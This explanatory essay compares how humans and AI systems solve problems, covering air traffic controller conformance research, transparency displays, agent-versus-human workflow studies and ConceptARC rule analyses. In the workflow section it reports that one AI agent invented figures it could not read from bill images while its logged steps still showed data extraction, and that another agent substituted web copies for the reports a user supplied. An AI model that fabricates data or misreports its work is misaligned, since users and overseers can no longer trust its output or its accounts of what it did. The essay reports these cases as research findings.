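# How humans and AI systems solve problems differently, and what this means for working together

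## What it means to solve a problem the same way

A person and a computer system working on the same problem may reach different answers that are both sound, or the same answer for different reasons. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, care about these differences because they affect whether people take a machine's advice and whether they can tell when it is bad. Much of the direct experimental work comes from air traffic control, where the operator (the person responsible for the task) is a controller who keeps aircraft a safe distance apart. Software can offer the controller an advisory, a specific solution that the controller may accept, change or reject.

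Take two aircraft of the same type, A and B, flying at the same height and speed on routes that cross at a right angle. If neither turns, both will reach the crossing point at the same moment. This is a conflict, meaning that the two are on course to pass closer than the required separation, which on the long en-route stretch of a flight is 5 nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Their closest point of approach, the smallest distance they will reach on their present courses, is zero. Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, sets out four ways to resolve the conflict with turns alone:

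- Turn A so that it passes behind B. If B is coming from A's right, this is also what the right-of-way rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization require.
- Turn B so that it passes behind A. Controllers often like to put one aircraft behind the other, and they do so without much regard for the right-of-way rule.
- Turn B so that it passes in front of A. This costs extra miles and probably more watching, but it works.
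- Turn both aircraft slightly, which keeps each close to its route and shares the detour more fairly.

Some simple geometry shows why a controller and an algorithm may part ways here. Suppose both aircraft are 40 miles from the crossing point and flying at 480 knots. For A to pass behind B with 5 miles to spare, A has to turn by about 10 degrees. If both aircraft turn right, about 5 degrees each is enough. The extra distance in a shallow detour grows roughly with the square of the angle, so two small turns cost less than one larger one: about 0.6 miles in total against 1.3, if the aircraft rejoin their routes 40 miles past the crossing. An algorithm that minimises total extra distance will therefore turn both. (Sending B in front of A also takes about 10 degrees, but the aircraft are then closest after 5.5 minutes instead of 4.6, so B has to hold its detour for longer.)

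A controller with a dozen other aircraft on the screen has different concerns. Turning only A takes one instruction to one pilot, and once A is safely aimed behind B, the pair needs little further attention, whereas turning both takes two instructions and leaves two aircraft to monitor. According to Westin, controllers look for solutions that take little effort and hold up well, and they tend to settle for one that is good enough. Many algorithms instead search for the least fuel or the shortest path.

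Neither is making a mistake, because any of the four solutions can be the mathematical optimum, depending on which criteria the calculation includes and how it weights them. Some controllers prefer to turn both aircraft, so the difference isn't strictly between people and machines. Real traffic also allows changes of speed and height, and a choice of when to act. Other aircraft and the shape of the airspace rule some options out, but usually more than one remains.

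### The solution and the reasoning behind it

So far the comparison has been between solutions. Here, a strategy means both the solution chosen (the product) and the reasoning that led to it (the process). The operator's strategy and the machine's can differ in either part or in both. The table gives a hypothetical example of each combination.

| | Same reasoning | Different reasoning |
|---|---|---|
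| **Same solution** | A controller and a program both turn A behind B because A is the slower aircraft. | A doctor and an image-reading program both report pneumonia. The doctor sees clouding in the lung; the program is responding to a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. |
| **Different solution** | A doctor and a dosing program adjust a drug by the same blood-pressure rule, but the program has an older reading and recommends a larger dose. | A controller turns A behind B to be done with the pair. A program turns both aircraft to save distance. |

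Agreement for different reasons is the hardest of these to notice. An operator is likely to ask why the machine's answer differs from hers, but when the two match she has little reason to look further, especially with other work waiting. She may also form a false belief about how the machine reached its answer. People often infer motives and methods from results, with colleagues as much as with machines, although a result cannot settle how anyone reached it. Westin expects an operator who sees her own solution on the screen to assume that the machine reasoned as she did. In the pneumonia case, this assumption does no harm until the hospital replaces its scanner. The program's reports then change although the patients' lungs have not, and after a long run of agreement the doctor has come to rely on the program.

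Westin argues that matching the operator's solution is most valuable when no objective standard determines the best answer, because the operator is then the best available judge. The right-angle conflict is one such case. When there is an objective standard, he puts more value on matching the operator's process, because a machine can apply her criteria more consistently than she does. But the process is much harder to identify, and designers mostly have to infer it from the pattern of her past solutions.

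### Conformance and transparency

Strategic conformance, or conformance for short, is the degree to which a machine's apparent way of solving a problem matches that of the individual operator. The definition refers to the individual because people in the same job solve problems differently. A program that resolves conflicts as the average air traffic controller would may still annoy the controller who uses it.

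The definition of conformance did not originally include the word "apparent". *Mismatches between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2011) defined conformance as similarity in both performance and underlying processes, though it noted in a footnote that outward similarity is not similarity of process. The 2017 thesis refers to apparent operations, and MAHALO, a later European research project on the same subject, describes the match as external, overt and observable. Experimenters can manipulate and measure conformance defined this way. But a machine can then be highly conformal while reasoning nothing like the operator, and the operator is least likely to notice the difference in that case.

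Transparency is the degree to which a system makes its reasoning, aims and limits clear to the operator. A transparent system should let her understand how it works and why it is acting as it is, and predict what it will do next. She need not see the algorithm itself, and Westin considers showing it neither practical nor feasible.

Conformance and transparency can vary independently. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, give each combination a nickname. "Peculiar AI" does a strange thing for reasons the operator understands, and "Confusing AI" does the right thing for reasons she cannot see. "Perfect AI" is both conformal and transparent, and "Stupid AI" is neither. "The right thing" here means what this particular operator would have done. In the right-angle conflict, a controller with one favourite solution would have to call the other three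 strange, even though all four keep the aircraft apart.

### Why researchers began to ask

Interest in conformance grew because air traffic controllers kept rejecting software meant to help find and resolve conflicts, or using it for something else. Air traffic was growing, and SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, aimed to triple airspace capacity between 2005 and 2020 without adding controllers. That required software to take over some of their work.

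Westin describes an American tool, the User Request Evaluation Tool, that warned air traffic controllers of upcoming conflicts. Its warnings often came after controllers had already seen the problem, and it did not fit how they managed conflicts. They ended up using it to replace their flight strips (the slips on which they track each flight) and to amend routes.

The Controller Resolution Assistant (CORA) was an attempt by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to match software more closely to its users. Its designers collected controllers' own strategies in a library, which the software used to offer a ranked list of about four solutions, meant to suit about 80% of controllers or more. In small trials, experienced controllers liked it overall, but they often checked whether a suggested solution would really work and spent a lot of time searching the list for one they preferred.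 Preferences also varied by place, with controllers in Lisbon favouring turns and those in Malmö favouring changes of height. Software designed around the typical controller still did not match individual controllers.

Another European project, ERASMUS, avoided the acceptance problem. Its software made speed adjustments too slight for controllers to notice, and it cut unresolved conflicts by up to 80%. Half of the controllers doubted that they needed access to its logic. Westin and colleagues were unsatisfied with this solution, and reasonably so, because controllers could not object to adjustments they did not know about. They could not have evaluated the adjustments either, since the software was doing a different task from theirs.

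Mismatched strategies may not explain the whole history of rejection. Westin notes that some tools predicted conflicts inaccurately or raised too many false alarms. Controllers may also have rejected tools because of how they changed the work. Bekier, Molesworth and Williamson (2011), in *Why Air Traffic Controllers Accept or Refuse Automated Technology*, found that controllers valued automation that was easy to use, relieved them of boring and standardised tasks, and kept them mentally challenged. A program that resolves conflicts may take away the part of the job that controllers enjoy, even if its solutions closely match their own.

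The project MUFASA (Multidimensional Framework for Advanced SESAR Automation) began in early 2011 to isolate the effect of matching a machine's way of solving a problem to the controller's. Its researchers asked whether a controller would accept advice from a machine that outwardly did the same task and solved it just as she did, or reject it simply because it came from a machine. They had no such machine, so they showed controllers disguised replays of the controllers' own earlier solutions. Controllers accepted these more often than a colleague's different solutions, though not in every case.

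MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation, where ATM stands for air traffic management) ran from June 2020 to late 2022 and added the second property. The project examined whether designers should build a machine that works like the operator or one that explains itself, and whether operators need both. Machine learning had made this a real choice. MAHALO planned to use one family of learning methods both to mimic an individual controller and to propose more efficient solutions that the controller might not have chosen. In trials with working controllers, personalisation had an effect, but not always in the same direction.

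The two halves of MAHALO's question, familiar solutions and explanations, can affect an operator's decision differently. She has a reason to accept a familiar solution whether or not the system is any good, but an explanation can give her a reason to reject it. The project's final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, uses a thought experiment to make this point. If a poor system shows how it works, controllers ought to accept less of its advice, and that would mean transparency was working as intended.

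Designers are still working on the same choice. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes software that selects its solutions from a ranked library of strategies, much as CORA did. Instructors and controllers can replay its history to check the selections against expert judgement. The replay is for training and review, because that much detail would burden a controller during routine work. According to *Solution space path planning* (2026), systems that learn their own strategies have a long way to go before controllers can use them in live operations.

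### Who acts when the operator says nothing

The consequences of a difference in strategy depend on who makes the final decision. Under management by consent, the machine acts only if the operator approves, while under management by exception, it acts unless the operator vetoes the action.

In MUFASA's main trial, an advisory stayed on the screen for 15 seconds, and the controller could accept or reject it at any point. The consent and exception conditions differed only if the controller hadn't answered when the time ran out. The advisory then lapsed under consent, leaving the controller to solve the conflict, while under exception the aircraft turned as advised. Controllers usually answered within about six seconds, so this rarely mattered, and the researchers found no difference between the two conditions. But the choice of condition would matter a lot to a controller too busy to answer,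 because under exception the machine's strategy takes effect unless she rejects it.

Engineers who think their software's solution is optimal have a reason to prefer management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator vetoes it, because waiting for approval delays the solution. But the right-angle conflict suggests that the best solution depends on whose burdens the calculation included. Neither exception nor consent protects against agreement for the wrong reasons, because an operator who sees her own solution will accept it whether she is asked to approve it or only allowed to veto it.

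### Should a machine work like a person at all?

Kirwan and Flynn took up this question in a 2002 literature review for the CORA project, and Westin tabulates their arguments. They see several advantages in a program that behaves like a good controller. Controllers will find it sensible from the start, which should foster trust. They can quickly work out why it made a suggestion, and its strategies have proved reliable over time. Controllers will also find it easier to tell when something goes wrong with the program.

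However, a program that only repeats what controllers do may bring no advantage. If controllers differ, no single strategy will suit them all. Experts also struggle to explain their own expertise, so designers may fail to capture it. Finally, the program will make the same mistakes as the controller.

Westin has a decent answer to the worry about differences among controllers. Any program that offers one kind of solution will suit some people better than others, whether or not it was modelled on humans, so he proposes fitting it to the individual. His answer to the charge that conformal solutions offer no advantage is more modest, since he does not expect them to be better than the operator's own. The gain has to come from operators being willing to use the system at all, and he suspects that this may matter mainly when a new tool is being introduced. He also warns that controllers can come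 to trust a conformal system regardless of how well it performs, so its appeal to them is a risk as well as a benefit.

The argument about checking conflicts with the argument about mistakes. A controller will easily catch a humanlike program's mistake if it is one no controller would make, such as turning an aircraft towards traffic it should avoid. But if the program has copied a misjudgement that she is prone to, its advice will look normal to her. This is error overlap, in which human and machine fail on the same cases more often than expected from their accuracies alone. It leaves the controller without a useful second opinion in the cases where she most needs one.

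## How human and machine strategies are compared

To measure how closely human and machine strategies match, researchers first have to decide what counts as solving a problem the same way. Some compare the finished solutions, while others compare the steps that lead to them or try to find out which cues and rules an answer depends on. Two solvers can match by one method and differ by another. Even within one method, the conclusion can reverse when the researcher describes the same behaviour in more detail.

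### Comparing solutions

In air traffic control, instructions are the easiest thing to record. A simulator can log which aircraft the controller moved, whether she changed its heading or speed, and the direction and size of any turn. Two solutions are similar if they share these features, but they rarely share all of them, so whoever compares the solutions has to choose which features count.

The right-angle conflict shows how much that choice matters. Suppose again that B comes from A's right, and consider the three solutions that turn only one aircraft.

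| Solution | Which aircraft turns? | Which aircraft ends up behind? | Where does the turning aircraft pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn A behind B | A | A | Behind |
| Turn B behind A | B | B | Behind |
| Turn B in front of A | B | A | In front |

Any two of these solutions agree on one feature and differ on the other two. If a controller turns A behind B and a program turns B behind A, they match only if the researcher asks whether the turning aircraft passed behind. (The direction of the turn adds nothing here, because a right turn by either aircraft takes A behind B.)

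MUFASA's disguised replays made sense only if controllers solved the same conflict consistently. Otherwise a controller might reject her own old solution because she would do something else today. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested this in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* with 14 Swedish participants (five experienced controllers and nine trainees). Each handled ten traffic scenarios in a simulator. Four contained the same right-angle conflict, and the other six showed different traffic so that participants would not recognise the repeats. All aircraft had to stay at the same height, so participants could only turn them or change their speed.

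Whether the participants looked consistent depended on how their solutions were described. Six consistently acted on the same aircraft, four on A and two on B. Seven consistently turned an aircraft to the right and one to the left, but only three kept turning the same aircraft to the right. Seven consistently ended up with A behind B and one with B behind A, matching the counts for direction, as the geometry would predict. More participants were consistent in whether the aircraft they acted on first went behind or in front of the other. Seven consistently went behind, four went in front, and three did each twice. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this measure, although they didn't all make the same choice.

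The last count is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. Only an even split counted as inconsistent, so participants passed if they did the same thing three times out of four. Someone who tossed a coin before each conflict would pass five times in eight, so about nine of 14 coin-tossers would look consistent, compared with the 11 participants in the study. It is more convincing that ten participants did the same thing all four times under at least one of the descriptions, but having several descriptions to choose from makes that easier too.

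Westin's thesis also uses recordings from the MUFASA controllers and compares solutions down to the exact heading. Controllers repeated their high-level choices but varied the turn direction and heading, and they disagreed with one another.

An operator's strategy is consistent only at some levels of detail. A controller may reliably resolve conflicts by turning one aircraft behind the other, but vary which aircraft she turns and what heading she gives it. A program that copies her last heading to the degree copies a choice she would not repeat. If a program merely keeps the aircraft apart, it matches every competent controller, so the match doesn't show that it conforms to her strategy. A model meant to imitate one controller has to be trained at a level in between, where her choices are stable and differ from her colleagues'. Such a level may not exist for some people. Westin and colleagues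 suspect that MUFASA may have defined consistency in the wrong way, in which case some of its "conformal" advisories matched a feature that the controller did not care about.

A person's consistency limits how closely a program can be expected to match their choices. If someone chooses the same aircraft in only three of four repeats of a problem, a program that matches them three times out of four is doing as well as can be expected.

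Logged instructions give an incomplete picture of a strategy. An analysis of only the first instruction misses that four participants tended to turn both aircraft. More importantly, the log doesn't include participants' reasons, and asking for them afterwards is of limited help. Participants' ratings of their own consistency correlated moderately with their behaviour. But when Westin and colleagues asked how they would prefer to solve the conflict, nobody proposed taking A behind B, although seven of them had consistently done so. Four said they would take B behind A, but only one had consistently done that. Controllers also often explained a choice by calling it obvious.

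### Comparing workflows

Resolving a conflict between two aircraft may take a single instruction, but longer tasks leave a record of intermediate steps. Comparing these steps comes closer to comparing the process. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) does this for office work, comparing people with AI agents, which are language models that operate software on their own.

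The 16 tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and drawing a logo. For each task the researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience, who could use any tools they liked, and ran four agents. This gave them 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings, which they turned into comparable steps as follows:

1. They recorded every mouse and keyboard action along with a screenshot. Merging consecutive keystrokes and scrolls cut the average human recording from 5,831 actions to 981.
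2. Software compared successive screenshots pixel by pixel and cut the recording where the picture changed sharply, for instance when someone switched from a browser to a code editor.
3. A language model joined neighbouring pieces that served the same purpose, since zooming in on a page changes the picture but not the job. It gave each piece a goal in plain English and grouped these into larger goals, up to the task as a whole.
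4. A language model then paired the steps of two workflows, and the researchers corrected the pairing by hand.

The similarity score is the share of all steps in both workflows that match a step in the other workflow. For example, if a person takes six steps and an agent takes four, and five of the person's steps and three of the agent's have matches, the score is eight out of ten, or 80%. The number of matched steps can differ between the two workflows because one broad step may match two narrower ones.

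Human and agent workflows matched on 83.0% of steps, and the matched steps came in the same order 99.8% of the time. People who worked without AI tools matched one another on 84.0% of steps. At this level of description, agents resembled people about as much as people resembled one another.

The agents worked very differently from the people. In one task, which involved cleaning and analysing data and then presenting the results, people used Excel or a programming notebook for the data and made their slides in PowerPoint or a similar program. The agents mostly wrote code, even for visual work such as logos, and their overall rate of using code was 93.8%.

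When Wang and colleagues compared the smaller steps inside each step, the agreement largely disappeared. Agents matched 34.9% of these smaller steps with people who used programs and only 7.1% with people who didn't. These figures are hard to interpret fully without knowing how well two people match at the same level, because a person using Excel and a person writing Python might score low too.

Some of this pattern follows from the method. At the top of the hierarchy there is only one step, the task, so everyone who attempts it matches perfectly. At the bottom are single actions, of which people took 981 on average and agents 34, so hardly any could match. Between these extremes, a researcher can get almost any figure by choosing which level to measure. The 83.0% is informative mainly because it can be compared with a human figure from the same level. The two are nearly equal, which is good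 evidence that people and agents divide these jobs into the same broad parts. That is unsurprising for many of the tasks, because anyone charting data has to find it first.

People who gave an AI tool a single step still matched independent workers on 76.8% of steps, while those who handed over the whole task matched on only 40.3%, because they spent their time reviewing and debugging the AI's output. By this measure, a person supervising an AI tool works less like an independent worker than an AI agent does. Judging from the reported percentages, however, only about three recordings show people handing over the whole task, so the 40.3% figure could easily reflect the quirks of those workers.

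A match between steps also does not show that both workers carried them out. One agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet, but it could not read the pictures, so it made up plausible numbers and continued. Wang and colleagues found that the goal written for such a step often just restated the user's instruction, so the workflow would show data extraction where the agent had invented the data. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied and searched the web for other copies. Across the tasks, agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% below people's despite the similar workflows.

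The measurements also call for some caution, because the same model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, joined the pieces, wrote the goals, proposed the matches and graded the quality of the workflows. Human checks agreed with its grades reasonably well, but goals written by one model may be more alike than the behaviour they describe. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones may rely less on code, which would change the finer comparison more than the coarse one.

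### Comparing cues and rules

Researchers can test what an answer is based on by changing the input and seeing whether the answer changes. In the earlier example, a program reports pneumonia because of a scanner's mark. If a researcher covers the mark, the program's report should change but a doctor's should not. She can score how similar the program and the doctor are by how often the same alteration changes both answers. This gives strong evidence about the cue she tests, but she has to think of that cue first. Covering part of an image may also change the program's answer simply because the program was not trained on images like that.

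Eye tracking records where a doctor looks on a lung image and for how long. Researchers can compare this record with a heat map of the regions that most affect a program's output, and score the overlap. The score is an imperfect measure of whether their strategies match, because a doctor may study a shadow and then dismiss it, and the doctor and the program may use the same patch of lung for different reasons.

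A third approach is to ask the solver to state its rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles built around simple ideas such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the change removes the top and bottom objects, which is how a human participant described it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro instead proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. That rule fits every example in the puzzle, but it relies on numbers that were used only to represent the colours in a text prompt.

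The researchers classified each rule by hand as intended if it captured the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, unintended if it fitted the examples in some other way, and wrong if it didn't fit them. Pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time on a sample. The table shows results for three models that received the grids as text and could run code, and for people in an earlier study who saw the grids as pictures.

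| Solver | Correct answers | Correct answers with intended rule | With unintended rule | With wrong rule | With unclassifiable or missing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

Judged by accuracy alone, o3 does slightly better than people, but about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of theirs. The same answer can therefore come from different rules, which matters when the puzzle changes. Claude, for example, had to identify the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of its bounding box, which gave the right answer for every grid in that puzzle but would fail if another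 shape filled a smaller share than the bottom one.

The gap between people and models is probably real, but its size is uncertain. People and o3 gave the intended rule at almost the same rate, and most of the difference between them lies in human rules that nobody could classify. If all of those were shortcuts, which is unlikely, people's shortcut rate would rise to about 26%, level with o3's. People's rules mentioned objects and shapes much more often than the models' rules did, and cells, rows and values less often, which suggests that people tended to see the puzzles differently.

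The difference in input is a bigger problem, because people who see colours cannot take shortcuts such as sorting them by code number. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might take the same shortcuts if they received the grids as numbers, but nobody has tested this. When the models received pictures instead, their accuracy dropped sharply, to 29.2% for o3. Yet o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it sometimes understood the change but failed to draw the result. Scoring answers alone overstated how humanlike the model was with text and understated it with pictures.

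In a small follow-up experiment in the same paper, the researchers replaced the digits in the puzzles with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and left everything else unchanged. They gave these puzzles to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. On the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, the benchmark on which ConceptARC is modelled, accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. The model therefore depended on the digits in some way. It may have used them for shortcuts like Gemini's, or it may have had more practice with grids written as digits. The results are consistent with both explanations.

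Asking for a rule also has a weakness, because a solver may state one rule and use another. In this study the stated rule fitted the model's answer in more than 90% of the cases that the researchers could check, but this does not prove that the rule produced the answer. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 of the puzzles, its rule fell into the same category all three times for only 54% to 56% of them, although the overall proportions barely changed. The models, like the controllers, were easier to predict in general than on any particular problem.

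*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026), a later paper from an overlapping team, examines what models can do with a rule once they have found it. It is based on the idea that a model that has grasped a rule should be able to write it as a program, recognise examples that break it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one and work backwards from a result. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, gave the right output grid for 63% to 89% of puzzles but passed all five tests for only 21% to 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude gave the right grid about equally often, but Gemini's score for passing all five tests was about 21 percentage points higher.

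Some of the drop occurs because passing five tests is harder than passing one. Beger and colleagues also report that models often contradicted a rule that they had correctly written as a program. When the program was right and another answer was wrong, the two agreed only 21% of the time. That figure is low almost by definition, because a wrong answer nearly always conflicts with a correct program. The models also took each test in a fresh session without seeing their program, so they may have settled on a different rule the second time. People might do the same, but the study did not formally compare them with the models.

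People contributed some of the wrong answers that the models had to recognise. The models were worst at spotting the kind of mistake that a person would make or invent. On a new set of puzzles, they accepted between 47% and 71% of the human-made errors as correct, a much higher share than for most software-generated errors. Some of these human answers may fit another reasonable reading of the examples.

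In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) examined the models' internals instead of asking the models to explain themselves. They generated 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%, so a single correct answer was weak evidence that it had found the puzzle's rule.

The researchers then recorded the model's internal activity after it had read the examples. They compared each puzzle with one that shared some property with it and one that didn't, and checked how often the model's internal representation of the puzzle was closer to that of the first. Chance would give 50%. At its highest, the figure was 73.4% for puzzles that shared an operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, and 64.5% for puzzles that shared one of the designers' concepts, such as "inside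 and outside". The grouping varied across the network, and the early layers grouped puzzles mainly by the layout of the grid.

Mondorf and colleagues say they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to solve anything. It is also unclear whether people would group the puzzles differently. A human annotator identified the intended concept for 96.75% of the puzzles, but chose from the designers' list of 16 concepts. Without the list, people might well have sorted the puzzles by operation too.

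## What displays and explanations reveal, and what they miss

Researchers can study a machine's strategy with recordings and repeated trials, but an operator deciding on an advisory has only a few seconds and the information on her screen. Designers can show her the limits of the problem, the machine's goal, or its reasons. These are different kinds of information, and a display that shows one of them well can make her think she understands the others too.

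### The geometry of a safe turn

MUFASA and MAHALO both used the Solution Space Diagram (SSD), a display of the headings and speeds that would keep an aircraft clear of others. When the controller selects an aircraft, the diagram appears around it. *An Investigation into the Use of Novel Conflict Detection and Resolution Automation* (Borst, Westin and Hilburn, 2012) describes an early version from Delft University of Technology. The idea comes from robotics, where a "velocity obstacle" is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision. In the SSD, it is the set of velocities that would bring an aircraft within 5 nautical miles of another.

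The calculation is easiest to follow from the point of view of one aircraft. To someone sitting in B, B seems to stand still while A approaches in a straight line. Let r be the arrow from A to B, and v the velocity of A relative to B. If neither aircraft turns again, the smallest distance between them will be:

closest distance = |r × v| / |v|

The top of the fraction equals the length of r times the length of v times the sine of the angle between them. Dividing by the length of v leaves the present distance times the sine of that angle, so the result depends on how far apart the aircraft are and how far A's relative motion points away from B. The aircraft are in conflict if the result is below 5 miles and they are still getting closer.

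In the right-angle conflict, both aircraft fly at 480 knots and are 40 miles from the crossing point, which puts them 56.6 miles apart. A's motion relative to B points straight at B, so the angle and the closest distance are both zero. This relative velocity is the sum of two arrows of equal length, A's own velocity and the reverse of B's, so it points midway between them. If A turns by 10 degrees, the relative velocity turns by 5. For equal speeds, the closest distance is therefore 56.6 × sin(turn/2).

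| A turns by | Closest distance | Time until closest if A turns right, behind B | Time until closest if A turns left, in front of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 2.5 miles | 4.8 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| 10° | 4.9 miles | 4.6 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| 15° | 7.4 miles | 4.4 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 20° | 9.8 miles | 4.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

A 10-degree turn falls just short, and the exact minimum is 10.1 degrees in either direction. On the SSD this appears as a forbidden band on a ring around A, reaching 10.1 degrees to each side of its present heading. The band widens as the aircraft approach each other. If the controller waits until both are 20 miles from the crossing point, she needs a turn of 20.4 degrees, about twice as much. (These figures ignore wind and treat turns as instantaneous, so in practice she would leave some margin.)

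The full diagram adds speed, with slower speeds nearer the centre and faster ones further out. The forbidden velocities form a triangle whose tip lies at B's velocity. If A keeps its heading, it has to slow to about 402 knots or accelerate to about 573 to get clear, which may be more than an airliner can manage at cruising height. But a 5-degree right turn is enough if A also slows by 45 knots. A ring drawn only for A's present speed would show that turn as unsafe.

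On the diagram, every option outside the forbidden area looks equally acceptable, including a right turn of 11 degrees, a left turn of 11 degrees and a right turn of 40 degrees. The diagram doesn't help with choosing among them, which is the strategic part of the work.

The diagram can also hide sound solutions, because it assumes that the other aircraft will carry on as before. Turning both aircraft 5.1 degrees to the right keeps them the required 5 miles apart, but before either has turned, that turn lies inside the forbidden band on both A's diagram and B's. B's band shifts only after A has turned, and then reaches 15.2 degrees to the left but just 5.1 to the right. A controller who wants to turn both aircraft therefore has to start with an instruction that the display marks as unsafe. The early SSD also left out changes of height, because it covered only the horizontal plane.

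People may not use the safe options a display shows them. In the first trials of the SSD, three retired air traffic controllers lost the required separation in half the scenarios, while two aerospace students never did. Borst and colleagues report that the controllers doubted the display's accuracy and usefulness, and suspect they relied on their own judgement instead. The comparison is weak because the students already knew the concept, the controllers had a lower-resolution screen, and the simulator changed between the two trials. Five people are too few to separate these effects.

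### Constraints, aims and reasons

Software draws an SSD from the positions and velocities of the aircraft, so the diagram would look the same whichever algorithm had produced the advisory. This limits what the operator can learn from it about the algorithm. If the program advises a 15-degree right turn, she can use the SSD to check that the turn is safe and see that it is larger than necessary, but the diagram doesn't show why the program advised the larger turn.

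Westin draws on research on tutoring systems to distinguish two kinds of transparency. A system has domain transparency if it helps the user understand the problem and its surroundings, and internal transparency if it helps her understand the system's reasoning. The SSD offers a lot of domain transparency. Designers can add some internal transparency by showing the machine's aim, such as the closest point of approach (CPA) it is trying to achieve.

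Knowing a program's aim can help an operator predict its advice in new situations. Suppose two programs give headings only in steps of 5 degrees. One chooses the smallest turn that keeps the aircraft at least 5 miles apart, and the other requires at least 7. When both aircraft are 40 miles from the crossing point, each program advises a 15-degree turn, because 10 degrees gives only 4.9 miles. The screen shows the same line and the same predicted CPA of 7.4 miles for both programs. At 50 miles, a 10-degree turn gives 6.2 miles, so the first program advises 10 degrees while the second still advises 15. An operator who knew each program's target could have predicted this difference. The predicted CPA alone would have misled her about the first program, because its wide margin came only from rounding the turn up to the next 5-degree step.

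The most detailed of MAHALO's three displays gave the controller the target CPA in words alongside the SSD. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes this display as including a text explanation. But the target does not explain why 7 miles is the right margin, or why the program turned A when turning B would have achieved the same distance.

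The best-known scheme for sorting such information comes from the US Army Research Laboratory. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, started from a theory of situation awareness in which a person first perceives the elements of a situation, then understands what they mean together, and finally projects what will happen next. They applied the same three steps to what an operator needs to know about an automated agent:

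- Level 1 is the agent's current state, its goals and intentions, and the actions it proposes.
- Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints and possibilities it considered.
- Level 3 is its projection of the future, including the likely consequences, the chance of success and any uncertainty.

In the original theory, awareness builds up through the levels, but in the transparency model they are separate aspects, and an operator may not need all of them. An operator short of time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. The table applies the model to an advisory from the program with the 7-mile target.

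| What the screen shows | Example | Level | What the operator still can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Turn A right by 15° | 1 | Whether it is safe, and why the program chose it |
| Aim | Keep the aircraft at least 7 miles apart | 1 | Why 7 miles, and why turn A |
| Constraints | Turns below 10.1° either way are unsafe | 2, if the program used the same constraints | Why it chose this safe turn over others |
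| Stated reason | "A is easier to reroute than B" | 2 | Whether this consideration affected the choice |
| Predicted outcome | Aircraft pass 7.4 miles apart in 4.4 minutes | 3 | Whether 7.4 miles was intended |

Level 2 here covers both the constraints, which are facts about the traffic that the operator can check herself, and the stated reason, which is a claim about what happened inside the machine. A designer could fairly say that an SSD provides level 2 information even if the program behind the advisory never calculated a forbidden zone.

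Westin also reviews research on systems that recommend products and services, which distinguishes explanations that justify a recommendation from those that describe how the system arrived at it and those that set out the trade-offs against the alternatives. For the right-angle conflict, a controller would probably most want to know the trade-offs, because all the leading options are safe. Telling her that the program's turn avoids a conflict gives her no reason to prefer it to her own choice.

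Showing people more information doesn't reliably help them. Westin describes two experiments by Bass and colleagues in which people judged how likely two aircraft were to come into conflict. In the first, showing the closest point of approach did not improve their judgements. The researchers attributed this to a confusing display and too little training. In the later experiment, showing it did help, but less than showing how uncertain the other aircraft's speed and heading were. Westin also found studies in which greater transparency slowed decisions and increased people's workload.

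Feedback from controllers is consistent with this. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines lessons from MAHALO and a second European project, ARTIMATION. In ARTIMATION, 11 controllers and 10 students did conflict-resolution tasks with three kinds of display. One showed only the chosen solution, another added a heat map of possible solutions, and a third explained the choice as a story built from data. The controllers were less optimistic than the students that the visualisations would improve performance, and participants considered extra transparency more useful for planning than for urgent work. The guidelines suggest that when time is short, a controller may need no explanation beyond the separation that an advisory aims for.

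Cocchioni and colleagues also recommend increasing transparency where the human and the system approach a problem differently. This is sensible when the operator can see the difference, because they then have a question that an explanation could answer. But in the pneumonia example, a system that detects differences by comparing solutions would find none, so it would not prompt the program to explain its reliance on the scanner's mark.

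### How a display changes its user's strategy

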